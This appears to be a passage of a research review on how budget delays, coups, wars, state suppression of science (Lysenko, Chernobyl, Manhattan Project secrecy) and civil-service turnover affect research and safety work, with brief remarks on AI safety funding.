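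Yearly totals hide long delays. A failure to agree on a budget shut down the US government from 1 October to 11 November 2025. By the end of March 2026, NIH had made 54% fewer competitive awards than in the same months two years before, but by the end of September it was only 2% behind. Tham and colleagues' results suggest that a delay of several months can cause laboratories to lose people even if all the money arrives. The number lost depends on how many of the waiting laboratories had no other grant.

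The number of grants also fell because NIH now pays for more of them in full at the start, instead of year by year. Paying in full for a five-year grant of $500,000 a year takes $2.5 million, which would otherwise cover the first year of five such grants. The share of competitive research project grants funded this way rose from about 10% in 2024 to 25% in 2025. Over the same period, the success rate of applications for research project grants fell from 19% to 13%, although a 13% rise in applications also contributed. AONL's *NIH research funding grant success rates fall in 2025* reports that the number of scientists winning R01 grants dropped from 7,720 to 5,885, and that the success rate for researchers within ten years of their degree fell from 26% to 19%.

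The administration disputes how to read these figures. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), health department spokesman Andrew Nixon blamed the shutdown for the delays and argued that upfront funding would help sustain long-term research, especially for younger scientists. Scientists who win a grant do benefit, because they no longer depend on yearly payments. However, those payments were fairly safe before 2025, and most of the danger came at renewal. Upfront funding therefore removes a risk that had been small, while making grants harder to get. NIH leaders acknowledged that the policy had probably contributed to fewer awards for early-career researchers. For 2026, Congress limited upfront funding to its 2025 level.

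These figures measure awards rather than research. AAMC describes interrupted experiments and clinical trials, staff cuts and smaller graduate programmes, but most papers that went unwritten in 2025 would have appeared in 2026 or later. The effect will also be hard to isolate, because the delays hit nearly every NIH laboratory at once, leaving few unaffected ones for comparison. Tham and colleagues avoided this problem by using the timing of individual renewals. A similar study of 2025 could compare laboratories whose grants happened to expire during the slowdown with those whose grants ran until 2027.

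### How far this applies to safety research

None of these studies examines safety research separately. Gross's study of military funding comes closest because the Defense Department was paying for research with a practical purpose, though that purpose was stronger weapons rather than safer technology.

The finding about laboratories with a single R01 grant probably also applies to safety teams with a single funder, because it depends on payroll and not on the subject of the research. Some AI safety groups were in this position when a major donor collapsed in 2022. A second funder offers the same protection as a second grant, provided the two don't fail together. Two government agencies that depend on the same late budget, for example, would offer little protection.

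Private money is a worse substitute for federal grants in safety research than in most other science. In Babina and colleagues' study, more of the results became private property when companies replaced federal grants. The public may pay more for a new coating if a chemist's sponsor owns it, but if an AI developer pays for tests of its own system and owns the results, the public may never learn that the system failed. A funding cut could therefore reduce what regulators know even if the number of safety researchers stays the same.

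Some safety work also can't make up for a gap in funding, even if later funding is generous. A team that checks groundwater around a nuclear waste store every month needs an unbroken record to tell a slow leak from ordinary variation. If its funding stops for a year, it permanently loses twelve measurements. Research on how to test an AI system can usually resume where it stopped, but the developer may have released the system by then.

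## Cross-country statistics on coups, regime crises and wars

Studies of purged professors or interrupted grants, such as Ganguli and Waldinger's work on Ukraine, follow one country through one shock. Economists use panel data, which cover many countries over many years, to find out what usually happens. Most of these panels measure national income, and hardly any include counts of papers or scientists. National income pays for science but can rise or fall without a similar change in science.

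### Coups and income

*Political Stability and Economic Prosperity* (2020) covers 180 countries, 2,660 regions within them and about 250,000 households. It uses coups to identify unstable periods because coups are hard to foresee. It finds that instability lowers growth by two to three percentage points, raises unemployment, and harms health and life satisfaction, especially among women.

Aya and Tucker (2026), economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), have since repeated the exercise with newer data in *Political Fragility*. They counted 308 coups and coup attempts between 1970 and 2023, of which 148 succeeded. Growth averaged just over 1% in the year of a coup and 4% in the same countries' ordinary years. But it had already slowed to 2.7% in the year before the coup, so a simple comparison would attribute some of the earlier slowdown to the coup. Aya and Tucker therefore gave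 more weight to coup-free cases that resembled the coup cases in life expectancy, trade, population growth, natural resources and number of recent coups. Compared with this group, and allowing for the previous year's growth, a coup reduced growth by 2.3 percentage points in the same year. Five years later, output was about 5% lower than it would otherwise have been. The weighting cannot correct for unrecorded factors, such as a quarrel among generals that scared off investors before it led to a coup.

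Grier, Grier and Moncrieff (2025), in *Uncertain Times*, found that income per head was 10% to 12% lower five years after a successful coup, twice the loss Aya and Tucker found, and that the gap had not begun to close. Their difference-in-differences method adjusts for differences between countries both by predicting each country's path and by reweighting the comparison group, and it gives the right answer if either adjustment is correct. The two estimates probably differ in part because Aya and Tucker included failed coups.

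Suppose a country with an income of $10,000 per head spends 2% of it, or $200, on research. An 11% fall in income would cut that to $178 if the share stayed the same. If the new government also reduced the share to 1.5%, research spending would fall to about $134 per head, a drop of a third. Income statistics alone can't show whether the share fell, stayed the same or rose, as it might under a government that valued research.

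Bennett, Bjørnskov and Gohmann (2025), in *Coup d'États, Institutional Change, and Productivity*, measured output per worker, which is a little closer to technology than income per head. In 39 countries between 1950 and 2012, a successful coup lowered it by 59% to 68%, while failed coups had no clear effect. The size of the loss is not believable, because if output per worker fell by 60% and income per head by only 11%, the share of the population at work would have to more than double. The direction is easier to accept, because average productivity kept rising after failed coups and fell after successful ones.

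### Disorder or the regime that follows

A coup causes disorder for days or months, and a successful one also installs a government that may last for decades. Bridge funding could keep a safety laboratory running through a few months of disorder, but it would be little help against a ruler who punished scientists for reporting bad news.

Meyersson (2016), in *Political Man on Horseback*, separated the effect of new rulers from the effect of the disorder around a coup by comparing successful coups with failed ones. Luck often decides whether a coup succeeds. In Spain in 1981, the plotters gave up soon after the king denounced them in public. In Chile in 1973, Augusto Pinochet's side supposedly kept the main loyal admiral out of action by cutting his phone lines and sabotaging his car. Both groups of countries went through an attempted coup, so much of the disorder cancels out and the remaining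 difference is mostly the effect of the new rulers.

The effect of successful coups depended on whom they overthrew. In more democratic countries, a coup lowered growth in income per head by as much as 1 to 1.3 percentage points a year for a decade, which would leave people 10% to 12% poorer than without the coup. Coups against elected leaders also damaged education, health and investment. In autocracies, Meyersson found small and uncertain effects, some of them positive, and suggested that coups there are often just how one ruler replaces another.

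Two of the other panels give a different picture.

| Study | Coups in democracies | Coups in autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| Meyersson | growth up to 1–1.3 points a year lower for a decade | small effects, sometimes positive |
| Bennett and colleagues | large loss of productivity after three years, none clear after five | large loss that grows with time |
| Aya and Tucker | growth 2.9 points lower in the first year, output 2.8% lower after five | growth 2.5 points lower in the first year, larger loss after five |

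Aya and Tucker's figures don't really contradict Meyersson's, because they also include failed coups, which leave a democracy in place. The differences between their two groups were also too small to rule out chance. Bennett and colleagues' result does conflict with Meyersson's, because they looked at successful coups separately and still found that the harm faded in democracies. Their estimates are so implausibly large that it is hard to give this result much weight, but the claim that coups do harm mainly when a democracy falls rests largely on Meyersson's study.

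Bennett and colleagues also tried to measure how much of the damage came from changes in institutions. These changes accounted for almost none of it three years after a coup and about a fifth after seven years, nearly all through weaker checks on the government from elections, courts, the press and civil society. They attribute most of the rest to uncertainty, as firms put off risky projects until they know the new rules, but the rest also includes any effect that their three measures of institutions missed.

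Grier and colleagues attribute the fall in income largely to lower investment, a weaker rule of law and more repression. The last two are features of the new regime, and they directly affect safety because an inspector who orders a plant to close relies on courts to uphold the order. These studies examined the rule of law and repression only as causes of lost income, so the harm to regulators could be larger than the economic figures suggest.

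Foreign governments add to the economic damage of a coup when they impose financial sanctions. Aya and Tucker found that a coup lowered growth in the same year by 1.4 percentage points without such sanctions and by 4.3 points with them. Other countries may have reserved sanctions for the worst coups, so the sanctions need not explain the whole difference.

### Crises with and without protest

In *The Economic Impact of Political Instability and Mass Civil Protest*, Matta, Bleaney and Appleton (2021) studied 48 regime crises between 1970 and 2011, meaning coups, major constitutional changes and government crises that threatened to bring down the regime. Thirty-eight of them also involved large strikes, riots or demonstrations. They applied the synthetic control method to each crisis, and in nearly every case left neighbouring countries out of the comparison group because turmoil spreads.

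In the 32 protest cases with a good match, income per head was 4.3% below the synthetic country's in the year of the crisis and 13.5% below it five years later. Only 19 countries were still in the data by then, so part of the growth in the gap may come from the change in which countries were included. In the eight usable crises without mass protest, income dipped by about 1% and then rose slightly above the synthetic country's.

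Protest alone does not seem to do the damage. Jong-A-Pin, whose classification Matta and colleagues used, had found that crises within a regime harmed growth but mass protest did not. If lost working days were the cause, crises with strikes should have done more lasting harm than crises with only riots or demonstrations, but the harm over the following five years was about the same. Matta and colleagues suggest that protests may be a sign of a deeper struggle for power, which makes businesses expect more upheaval. They couldn't test this properly because they had no measure of how severe each crisis was. For a laboratory, a change of leaders within the same elite may therefore matter much less than it appears to.

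### Wars and research

*Macroeconomics of War and Recovery* (Balima, Ladreit and colleagues, 2026), another IMF study, examined 170 outbreaks of conflict in 194 countries since 1946. Output in the country where fighting took place fell by about 3% at the outset and by about 7% within five years, typically more than after a banking, currency or debt crisis. In major wars, private consumption and investment shrank while government consumption held roughly steady, which fits a shift of public money towards defence. Research funding could disappear even if that total barely changed. Once peace came, economies recovered mostly because people went back to work, and productivity stayed low.

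*Conflicts and Growth* (Sever, 2024) comes closest to studying research itself. Sever compared manufacturing industries within the same country and year, so shocks that hit all of them equally, such as a currency collapse, did not affect the comparison. He ranked industries by how much large American firms in each spend on research, then measured the effect of civil conflict on them in 114 economies between 1980 and 2018. In each year of conflict, growth in output per worker fell by 1.5 percentage points more in machinery, which relies heavily on research, than in paper products, which do not. If output per worker grew by 4% a year in paper products and 2.5% in machinery during a five-year war, machinery would end about 7% behind.

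Sever found no rebound in the two years after a conflict, which suggests that firms had cancelled research projects or shelved them for a long time. Research is easy to cut in a crisis because its returns come late and its equipment is hard to resell. The study covered manufacturing firms, so its findings may not apply to public safety laboratories, which have no products to sell and no investors to lose.

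A direct test would count scientific papers, as Wig and Gjerløw set out to do in *How War Shapes Science*, using 60 million publications from 1950 to 2020. They planned to estimate the effect of war on papers per head, on separate academic fields, and on universities close to the fighting. The conference abstract describes the design but gives no results. Results by field would be especially useful here because they could show whether, for example, nuclear engineering holds up better in wartime than biology.

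Raw counts of papers from the Persian Gulf show how differently countries' scientific output can develop after a war. According to *Iran's scientific dominance and the emergence of South-East Asian countries* (2016), Iran's output fell in the first half of the 1980s, during its war with Iraq, but doubled about every three years from the early 1990s until 2011. Kuwait's output seems never to have recovered from the much shorter war of 1990–1991. The counts can't explain the contrast, and the number of papers in international databases was growing in any case, but a country's wartime losses are evidently a poor guide to its scientific output twenty years later.

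### Academic freedom

Governments can restrict scientists without any war or coup. *Academic freedom and innovation* (Audretsch, Fisch and colleagues, 2024) compared an index of academic freedom, based on the V-Dem project's democracy data, with patents in 157 countries from 1900 to 2015. When academic freedom rose by one standard deviation, patent applications were 41% higher two years later, and citations to a country's patents were 29% higher after five years.

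Countries that free their universities often improve much else at the same time. To account for this, Audretsch and colleagues used the level of liberal democracy to predict academic freedom, and then related the predicted part to patents. The estimates stayed large, but the method assumes that democracy affects patents only through academic freedom. It almost certainly affects them in other ways too, for instance through courts that protect inventors. The 41% is therefore better read as the gap that goes with a freer political system as a whole.

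This panel includes the leading scientific countries. Between 2011 and 2021 the index, which runs from 0 to 1, fell by 0.15 in the United States, 0.13 in Britain and 0.12 in China. It fell by about 0.4 or more in Brazil, Turkey and India. Audretsch and colleagues regard the decline as a serious threat to innovation, but their patent data stop in 2015, so they did not test its effects. China is an awkward case for their view because it scored below 0.25 in 2021, yet they list it among the countries that file the most patents.

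### Countries that lead in science

Most of these estimates describe places very unlike the United States, Britain or China. In Aya and Tucker's data, average life expectancy was 56 in the coup cases and 67 in the others. Their weighting favours comparison countries that are also poor, which makes the estimate more reliable for countries where coups happen. The damage may also come about in ways that hardly exist in a rich country. For example, most countries that have coups depend on foreign aid, which donors often withdraw afterwards.

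Matta and colleagues' country results include a few cases closer to the United States and Britain. Over the five years after its crisis, income per head averaged about 2% below the synthetic path in Italy, 5% in Australia, 13% in Spain and 20% in Greece. Australia was an exception to the general rule, because its crisis involved no mass protest. Estonia came out 13% ahead, but it had too few years of earlier data for a reliable match. The figures for Ireland are identical to those for Honduras, which looks like a copying error. These cases are too few and too varied to predict what a crisis would do to American or British income, let alone research.

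The panel studies may either exaggerate or understate the danger to a leading country. Rich states can borrow to keep laboratories open, but they have far more research to lose, and Sever's results suggest that research-intensive work suffers most. He limits his findings to civil conflicts, mostly in less developed countries, and notes that large international wars involving advanced economies may speed up technological progress.

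The panels also omit the kinds of instability that leading countries are most likely to have. A budget dispute that shuts down the American government for six weeks doesn't threaten to bring down the regime, so it would not count as a crisis in Matta and colleagues' data, even though American laboratories have lost staff because of delays that long.

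## Wartime research and stable regimes that suppressed science

Sever's suggestion that large wars may speed up technological progress in advanced economies fits the United States in the Second World War, when the government paid for far more research than it ever had in peacetime. The Soviet Union after the war complicates the link between stability and scientific capacity in a different way. The Communist Party held power securely for decades, yet biologists who were right about genetics lost their jobs, and dangerous flaws that engineers found in a nuclear reactor were not fixed.

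### The wartime research office

In June 1940, eighteen months before the United States entered the war, the engineer Vannevar Bush persuaded President Roosevelt to set up a committee of civilian scientists to work on weapons. A year later the committee became part of the larger Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which Bush led.

OSRD relied mainly on contracts with universities and companies. Its scientists asked the Army and Navy what they needed, then looked for the group best equipped to do the work, usually without open competition. A contract described a problem and left the method largely to the contractor. The office paid the costs and a share of overheads, aiming for contractors to neither make nor lose money. By the end of the war it had signed more than 2,200 contracts worth about half a billion dollars, or roughly $9 billion in 2022 prices. The Massachusetts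 Institute of Technology, the largest contractor, developed radar. Others worked on penicillin and on fuzes that explode a shell near its target.

In *America, Jump-Started* (2023), the economists Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat traced the inventions that OSRD had paid for, and compared places and technologies that had received a lot of its money with those that had received little. After the war, patenting grew faster where OSRD had spent more, and the gap lasted until at least the 1970s, although the office closed in 1947. These places also gained more high-technology companies and jobs. Gross and Sampat think the effect lasted because companies and engineers settle near others in the same field. American invention as a whole also shifted permanently towards the technologies that OSRD had funded.

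The gap between places may overstate the country's gain if engineers moved to where the contracts were, just as refugees can distort a comparison between countries. The shift between technologies may also overstate it, since engineers who took up electronics were no longer available for other work.

### A dissenting view

The economist Alexander Field (2023), in *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, disputes the idea that the war made American industry more productive. He found that total factor productivity, the output factories get from a given amount of labour and capital, fell by 5.1% a year between 1941 and 1945, or about 19% in total. In 1948 it was still about 9% below its 1941 level.

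In *The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization for the Second World War*, Field attributes weak wartime productivity to the sudden change in what factories made and to enemy action that cut supplies of natural rubber and, on the East Coast, petroleum. Workers got better at building military equipment, but he argues that most of what they learned applied only to products that the country stopped making around the end of the war. He also thinks the war interrupted the innovation of the 1930s. His earlier paper, *The impact of the Second World War on US productivity growth* (2008), found that productivity in the private nonfarm economy grew more slowly from 1941 to 1948 than before or after. In it, he also doubted that military research had produced large civilian benefits.

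Field's results and those of Gross and Sampat can both be right, because factories can lose efficiency in the 1940s while the places that did the research invent more in the 1960s. The two sides do disagree about what would have happened without the war, since Field believes that innovation was already going well before the war diverted it. Either way, the research money quickly produced the particular weapons and medicines the government wanted.

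The United States also fought almost the entire war abroad. No enemy bombed its universities, as the Allies bombed Germany's. Its government was never in danger, and it held its 1944 presidential election on schedule. OSRD is therefore strong evidence that war can increase research, but weak evidence about political instability. A state that was losing territory or could no longer collect taxes would struggle to sign and pay for 2,200 contracts.

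### Safety work on the atomic bomb

OSRD oversaw early research on the atomic bomb before the Army took it over as the Manhattan Project. Safety research began in the spring of 1942 at the University of Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory, because its physicists knew that many early researchers on radioactive materials had died young. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Effects of Radiation* (2014), the laboratory's director, Arthur Compton, hired the radiologist Robert Stone to run a health division that would protect workers and the public. Dose limits had existed for nearly a decade, but nobody had yet done the health studies that later limits were based on, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's history *75 years of science and technology*.

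The war created the profession of health physics, whose name came partly from the Manhattan Project's secrecy, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Health Physics & Nuclear Medicine During the Manhattan Project*. Its specialists developed instruments quickly. Workers' first devices could not detect neutrons, but by 1944 the project had a film badge that could. However, the National Academies' *Evaluation of Manhattan Project Records for Veteran Health and Exposure Assessments* (2025) found that the safety teams often had too few staff to keep up with routine monitoring. Women often received no badge, and a zero in the records may mean that nobody took a measurement.

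Safety staff also lost authority. In the spring of 1943 General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, became frustrated that efforts to define radiation hazards threatened to slow work on the bomb. According to the Nuclear Museum, he set up a military medical section that could overrule Stone's division. To lead it, he chose Stafford Warren, a radiologist who had worked extensively for the Eastman company and knew the demands of industrial production.

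The project studied the danger that plutonium posed to its own workers. In August 1944 a vial of plutonium burst in the face of Don Mastick, a 23-year-old chemist at Los Alamos, and he swallowed some of the laboratory's entire 10-milligram supply. The health director pumped his stomach but could not tell how much plutonium remained in his body. That same month the laboratory's director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, authorized research on detecting plutonium in the body. In March 1945 urine samples suggested that some workers might have had more in their bodies than was then considered safe.

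Between 1945 and 1947, doctors injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium to learn how much of it the body excretes. ACHRE, a presidential advisory committee that in the 1990s investigated earlier American radiation experiments, found that the results helped create a monitoring method that was still in use, with small changes, fifty years later. The patients had no chance of benefiting. Only one of the 16 surviving medical charts contained evidence of consent.

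The amount of plutonium that officials would allow in a worker's body changed several times:

| Date | Limit, micrograms | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1943 to spring 1945 | 5 | comparison with radium |
| Spring 1945 to 1949 | 1 | animal data showing that plutonium settles in a different part of the bone |
| September 1949 conference | 0.1 | animal tests suggesting that plutonium was up to 15 times as toxic as radium |
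| January 1950 onwards | 0.5 | a recalculation after a protest from Los Alamos |

Wright Langham, of the health division at Los Alamos, had warned that the 1949 figure might add millions of dollars to building costs and reduce the laboratory's productivity. He also had scientific objections, including new data on workers who had painted watch dials with radium. Four days after his letter, a small group of experts met in Washington without taking minutes. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that had taken over from the Manhattan Project, then adopted the higher figure. Production pressure therefore influenced safety limits in peacetime as well as in war.

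### The first test and its neighbours

The project was less careful with people outside its laboratories. Before Trinity, the first atomic bomb test, two Los Alamos scientists warned that radioactive dust might force the evacuation of nearby towns. According to the Nuclear Museum, when a doctor took a report about fallout to Groves, Groves asked whether he was a propagandist for the Hearst newspapers. Groves did approve monitoring and evacuation plans, largely because he feared lawsuits. But President Truman was about to meet Stalin and wanted to know whether the bomb worked, which left little time to delay the test.

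The National Security Archive (2024) reports that Oppenheimer approved evacuation around the Trinity test only if people's total exposure reached 60 to 100 roentgens, which was 600 to 1,000 times the daily limit of 0.1 roentgen. Army agents mapped everyone living within forty miles but missed several ranch families, who received significant doses. Warren told Groves afterwards that the dust had been potentially very dangerous over an area almost 30 miles wide and 90 miles long. According to OSTI's *Safety and the Trinity Test*, a US Energy Department history, Warren wanted any later test to have at least 150 miles of empty land around it. The National Cancer Institute has since estimated that fallout could account for 9.7% of the thyroid cancers among people who lived in New Mexico in 1945.

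Wartime money did the most for research on safety questions that affected production. Illness among plutonium workers hurt the project, but Groves worried about sick ranchers mainly because they might sue.

Secrecy continued after the war. A 1947 AEC memo, quoted by the Deseret News in *Fear of suits, bad publicity fueled secrecy* (1994), ordered staff to classify documents about human experiments that might upset the public or lead to lawsuits. ACHRE's *The AEC's Reaction* concludes that the commission kept the plutonium injections secret for these reasons, not for national security. AIP's *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (1995) reports that the same committee judged that the secrecy and later dishonesty had probably done more harm than the radiation. The United States was a democracy at peace, and its working courts were one reason officials wanted secrecy.

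### Lysenko

Soviet biology suffered much worse suppression. Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist, rejected the theory of genes and claimed that plants could pass on changes caused by cold or other conditions around them. Soon after a famine, he promised the government quick gains in harvests, and Stalin supported him. Nikolai Vavilov, the country's leading plant geneticist, opposed Lysenko. The police arrested Vavilov in 1940, and he died in prison in 1943.

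In August 1948 Lysenko told the Soviet agricultural academy that the Communist Party's Central Committee had approved his report. Universities stopped teaching genetics, and by a common estimate about 3,000 biologists lost their posts. Lysenko lost control of biology only after Nikita Khrushchev, who had also protected him, fell from power in October 1964. By then scientists elsewhere had discovered the structure of DNA and were working out its code.

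This was a loss for safety research too, because genetics explains how radiation causes hereditary damage. The Soviet Union had started its first reactor for making plutonium two months before the 1948 meeting. Some geneticists could continue studying radiation inside the nuclear programme, whose managers were powerful enough to protect them, but others had no such protection.

The disorder of the 1930s, with its famine and purges, helped Lysenko rise. But his power was greatest after 1948, when nobody seriously threatened the regime. The state kept funding biological research while forbidding its most important theory, so money was not the main problem. The removal of the ruler who protected him, the kind of event counted as a shock in statistics on instability, allowed genetics to recover.

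### Chernobyl

The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986 was an RBMK, a Soviet design that used water to cool the fuel and graphite to sustain the chain reaction. Water absorbs neutrons, so in some conditions the reaction sped up when the water turned to steam, which produced still more steam. The control rods, which were supposed to stop the reaction, had graphite sections at their ends. When a fully raised rod began to descend, the graphite pushed water out of the lower part of the core and briefly sped up the reaction there. Pressing the emergency button, which lowered the rods, could therefore increase the reactor's power.

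*The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), by an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency, concludes that this effect was probably a decisive factor in the explosion. It includes a Soviet commission's findings on how much specialists had known beforehand.

| Date | What specialists learned or proposed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1975–1976 | After an accident at the Leningrad plant, a ministry commission recognized dangers in the design and asked for a faster shutdown system. | The official explanation was a manufacturing defect. Nobody told the people running other plants the real cause, and the faster system came only after Chernobyl. |
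| 1977 | The chief design engineer proposed inserting extra rods from below in an emergency, to offset the rod effect. | Most RBMK reactors, including the one that exploded, never adopted the change. |
| 1980 | A design institute found that keeping few rods in the core made the reactor less stable, and that its power could become very uneven at low levels. | The designers set no limit on running at low power. |
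| Late 1983 | Tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania and at Chernobyl's new Unit 4 measured the rod effect. | The chief design engineer told the plants that he would limit how far they could raise the rods. Nobody imposed the limit. |

Some staff may have seen the effect before 1983. A letter about the Ignalina tests, translated by Forgotten Chernobyl, mentions slightly weaker effects in earlier tests at Chernobyl's Units 3 and 4.

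Secrecy explains only part of this record. The government concealed the cause of the Leningrad accident, but news of the Ignalina tests reached the other plants. Many specialists apparently believed that the dangerous conditions would never occur. The Soviet commission also thought the designers had never calculated how bad the consequences could be, partly because Soviet computers and programs were outdated. Adequate models of the reactor became available only shortly before the Chernobyl accident.

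Nobody outside the Soviet nuclear industry had the power to make the reactor's designers investigate its safety. Until 1984 the committee that supervised nuclear safety belonged to the ministry responsible for reactor design. The design violated Soviet safety rules, but the regulator approved its safety documents because they did not list the violations.

Production targets added to the danger. According to the Institution of Chemical Engineers, Chernobyl's Unit 4 was started up at the end of 1983 without some of its preliminary tests in order to meet a deadline. One of the missing tests was meant to show whether a turbine that was slowing down could still power the cooling pumps. Staff were running this test when the reactor exploded.

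That night the operators had raised almost all the rods. The rules required a reserve equivalent to 15 rods in the core, but operators thought the reserve was meant to keep the power evenly spread. The instruments that calculated it were about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a figure. Later research showed that with a reserve of only 7 rods, an emergency shutdown would speed up the reaction for the first eight seconds.

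In August 1986 Soviet experts told a meeting in Vienna that an unlikely series of operator violations had caused the accident, and did not mention the fault in the rods. Yet the authorities had already announced technical changes, including keeping the rods partly lowered, less than six weeks after the explosion. Soviet experts first acknowledged the rods' effect to a foreign audience in 1987.

The IAEA group revised its account in 1992 to put more blame on the design, but still criticized the operators for changing the test while it was under way. Anatoly Dyatlov, the senior engineer in charge that night, rejected much of this criticism. He argued in Nuclear Engineering International that one of the conditions the group faulted was permitted by the regulations and unavoidable in normal operation, so a reactor that could explode under it should not have been running. His own reputation was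 at stake, but the designers' rules support his argument on this point.

### Order without bad news

Between 1975 and 1986 the Soviet Union had no coup, civil war or collapse in research funding, and power passed in an orderly way when its leaders died. Its engineers could find the RBMK reactor's faults and propose repairs, but they could not publish a warning that would embarrass the ministry, and no independent regulator could close a reactor until the ministry acted on their warnings.

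A score for political stability can therefore be a poor guide to safety. A stable country can pay its scientists on time and still teach them that reporting a fault will end their careers. The penalties were milder under American secrecy about radiation, but officials there also suppressed results that might slow their programme or damage its reputation. Elections and courts did not prevent this, although they made it possible for a presidential committee to open the files nearly fifty years later. AI developers face the same temptation to suppress results when they control who may test their systems.

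The Soviet commission that published the reactor's faults in detail began work in 1990 and reported in 1991, the year the state collapsed. Greater freedom to speak had come several years earlier, under Mikhail Gorbachev, and had helped to weaken the regime, so the timing of the report does not show that the collapse was good for nuclear safety. Scientists could now criticize a reactor openly, but they were about to lose most of their pay.

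## Turnover, politicization and polarization among officials

The Soviet nuclear regulator was weak partly because, until 1984, it belonged to the ministry whose reactors it supervised. Regulators in democracies usually have more independence, but their leaders regularly change after elections. The harm depends on how far down the staff changes go and whether the new leaders choose people for their expertise. Political scientists call it politicization when a government chooses or directs officials based on political loyalty rather than expertise.

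### From an election to a missed fault

Suppose a new government thinks the agency that inspects chemical plants is too strict. The minister stops asking the senior engineers for advice. Some of them could earn more in industry and had stayed because their advice counted, so they resign. Their deputies become acting heads and put off decisions that would bind a permanent successor. Eventually the minister appoints supporters who know less about chemistry and have little reason to pass on bad news. Seeing this, fewer younger inspectors spend the years it takes to learn to recognize a failing valve, because the effort is worthwhile only if they expect to stay and have a say.

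Plant owners also react to the prospect of a change of government. Suppose a new rule requires equipment that costs $10 million, and a plant that ignores the rule pays fines of $2.5 million a year for five years. Complying is cheaper than paying the full $12.5 million in fines. But if an election after the first year has an even chance of bringing in a government that will repeal the rule, the expected fines fall to $7.5 million ($2.5 million for the first year plus half of the remaining $10 million). The owner then has a financial reason to wait, and the plant runs without the equipment even if the rule survives.

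This sequence can break at any point. The engineers may stay out of loyalty to the agency, and the new head may be better than the old one. Researchers have measured several of the steps, though mostly in agencies that do not work on safety.

### Who leaves

After American elections, departures rise mainly among the most senior career officials. Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016), in *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the U.S. Federal Government*, studied the records of 3.5 million federal employees from 1988 to 2011, excluding political appointees and the Defense Department. They focused on the Senior Executive Service, about 7,000 career managers who work directly under the appointees. In a normal year 7.7% of these managers left, compared with 9.3% in a president's first year, a difference of about 110 people.

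Departures rose further where the president's politics clashed with the agency's mission, as when a Republican president took charge of an agency that experts had rated as liberal. They also rose where the president gave the agency's work little attention, which Bolton and colleagues measured by the share of the yearly State of the Union address devoted to that work.

| Situation of the agency | Senior career managers who leave within three years |
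|---|---|
| No new president, no clash, high priority | 19.8% |
| New president | 21.2% |
| New president and a clash | 24.0% |
| New president, a clash and low priority | 25.9% |

In the worst case, an agency with 20 such managers would lose five instead of four. The effect of a clash faded after the third year, and in second terms it reversed. Bolton and colleagues suggest that by then appointees trusted their career staff, or that those who left had been replaced by people who got on better with the administration.

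Departures among experienced professionals one level down fell slightly in a president's first year, perhaps because people hoped to be promoted into the empty posts. This is reassuring for safety agencies, whose inspectors and scientists mostly work below the top. But the data end in 2011, long before the departures of 2025, and do not measure how good the people who left were.

The effect of losing experts is hard to measure because people often leave offices that are already in trouble. Decarolis, Giuffrida and colleagues (2019), in *Bureaucratic Competence and Procurement Outcomes*, avoided this problem by studying the deaths of certain employees, which lower an office's competence for reasons unrelated to its contracts. They found that more competent US purchasing offices had fewer delays, cost overruns and renegotiated contracts, and that cooperation within the office seemed to explain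 much of the difference. If so, an expert's departure also reduces what the remaining colleagues can accomplish together.

### Empty posts at the top

At any time, 30% or more of the leadership jobs in Cabinet departments lack a Senate-confirmed appointee, according to the Center for Presidential Transition's *Recent Academic Research Confirms Detrimental Effects of Leadership Vacancies* (2024). Piper and Lewis (2023), in *Do Vacancies Hurt Federal Agency Performance?*, used a 2020 survey of federal executives to compare agencies with and without confirmed leaders. Executives at agencies with posts vacant for three or four years rated their agency's performance about one standard deviation lower, partly because those agencies did less long-term planning. That difference would move an agency from the middle of a group of 100 to about 16th from the bottom.

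Richardson, Piper and Lewis (2026), in *Measuring the Impact of Appointee Vacancies on US Federal Agency Performance*, built a performance score comparable across agencies, using ratings by executives who work closely with the agencies they assess. They found that vacancies were associated with worse performance. The study cannot show that the vacancies caused all of the poor performance. A president who cares little about an agency may leave its top jobs unfilled and also cut its budget, and the executives would then rate it lower for both reasons.

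The University of Chicago's Center for Effective Government concludes that using acting officials instead of confirmed ones generally hurts performance and accountability, but that acting officials sometimes bring expertise the agency needs. For example, a career engineer who runs a reactor inspectorate for a year may know far more about reactors than the eventual appointee.

### Officials whose party is out of power

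Most American officials keep their jobs when the presidency changes hands, so many work for a president they probably voted against. Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2023), in *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, matched federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations to test whether these officials do worse work.

Spenkuch and colleagues checked whether presidents had filled the civil service with supporters. Among political appointees, who held about 0.24% of federal positions, the share of Democrats was 49 percentage points higher under Democratic presidents than under Republican ones. In the career service, the share of Democrats hardly changed when the presidency changed parties. They found only a small partisan tilt in the hiring of new senior executives, and no meaningful effect of party on pay or transfers.

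The study measures performance among procurement officers, who award and monitor government contracts, because they do comparable work with measurable results. The data cover about 1.08 million contracts for services and construction and more than 15,000 officers. The study compares each officer's contracts under a president of the officer's own party with those under a president of the other party. When Barack Obama succeeded George W. Bush, for instance, Democratic officers gained a president of their party and Republican officers lost one. Comparing the same person's work in different years removes the effect of differences in natural ability between officers.

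The average contract cost 18.6% more than planned. When the officer and the president belonged to the same party, the overrun was about 1.1 percentage points smaller (6% of the average). The gap was larger on contracts above $25,000 and close to zero on smaller ones. On contracts planned to last at least 148 days, officers of the president's party also had delays about 4% shorter than average.

Officers received similar contracts whichever party held the White House, and good work helped their chances of promotion just as much, so neither workload nor career incentives explain the difference. Spenkuch and colleagues think morale is the likeliest cause. In a government survey with more than 5 million responses, officials reported more effort and a stronger attachment to their agency's mission when their party held the presidency. The survey doesn't ask about party, so the researchers estimated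 it from each person's department, sex and minority status, which makes the evidence on morale weaker than the evidence on contracts.

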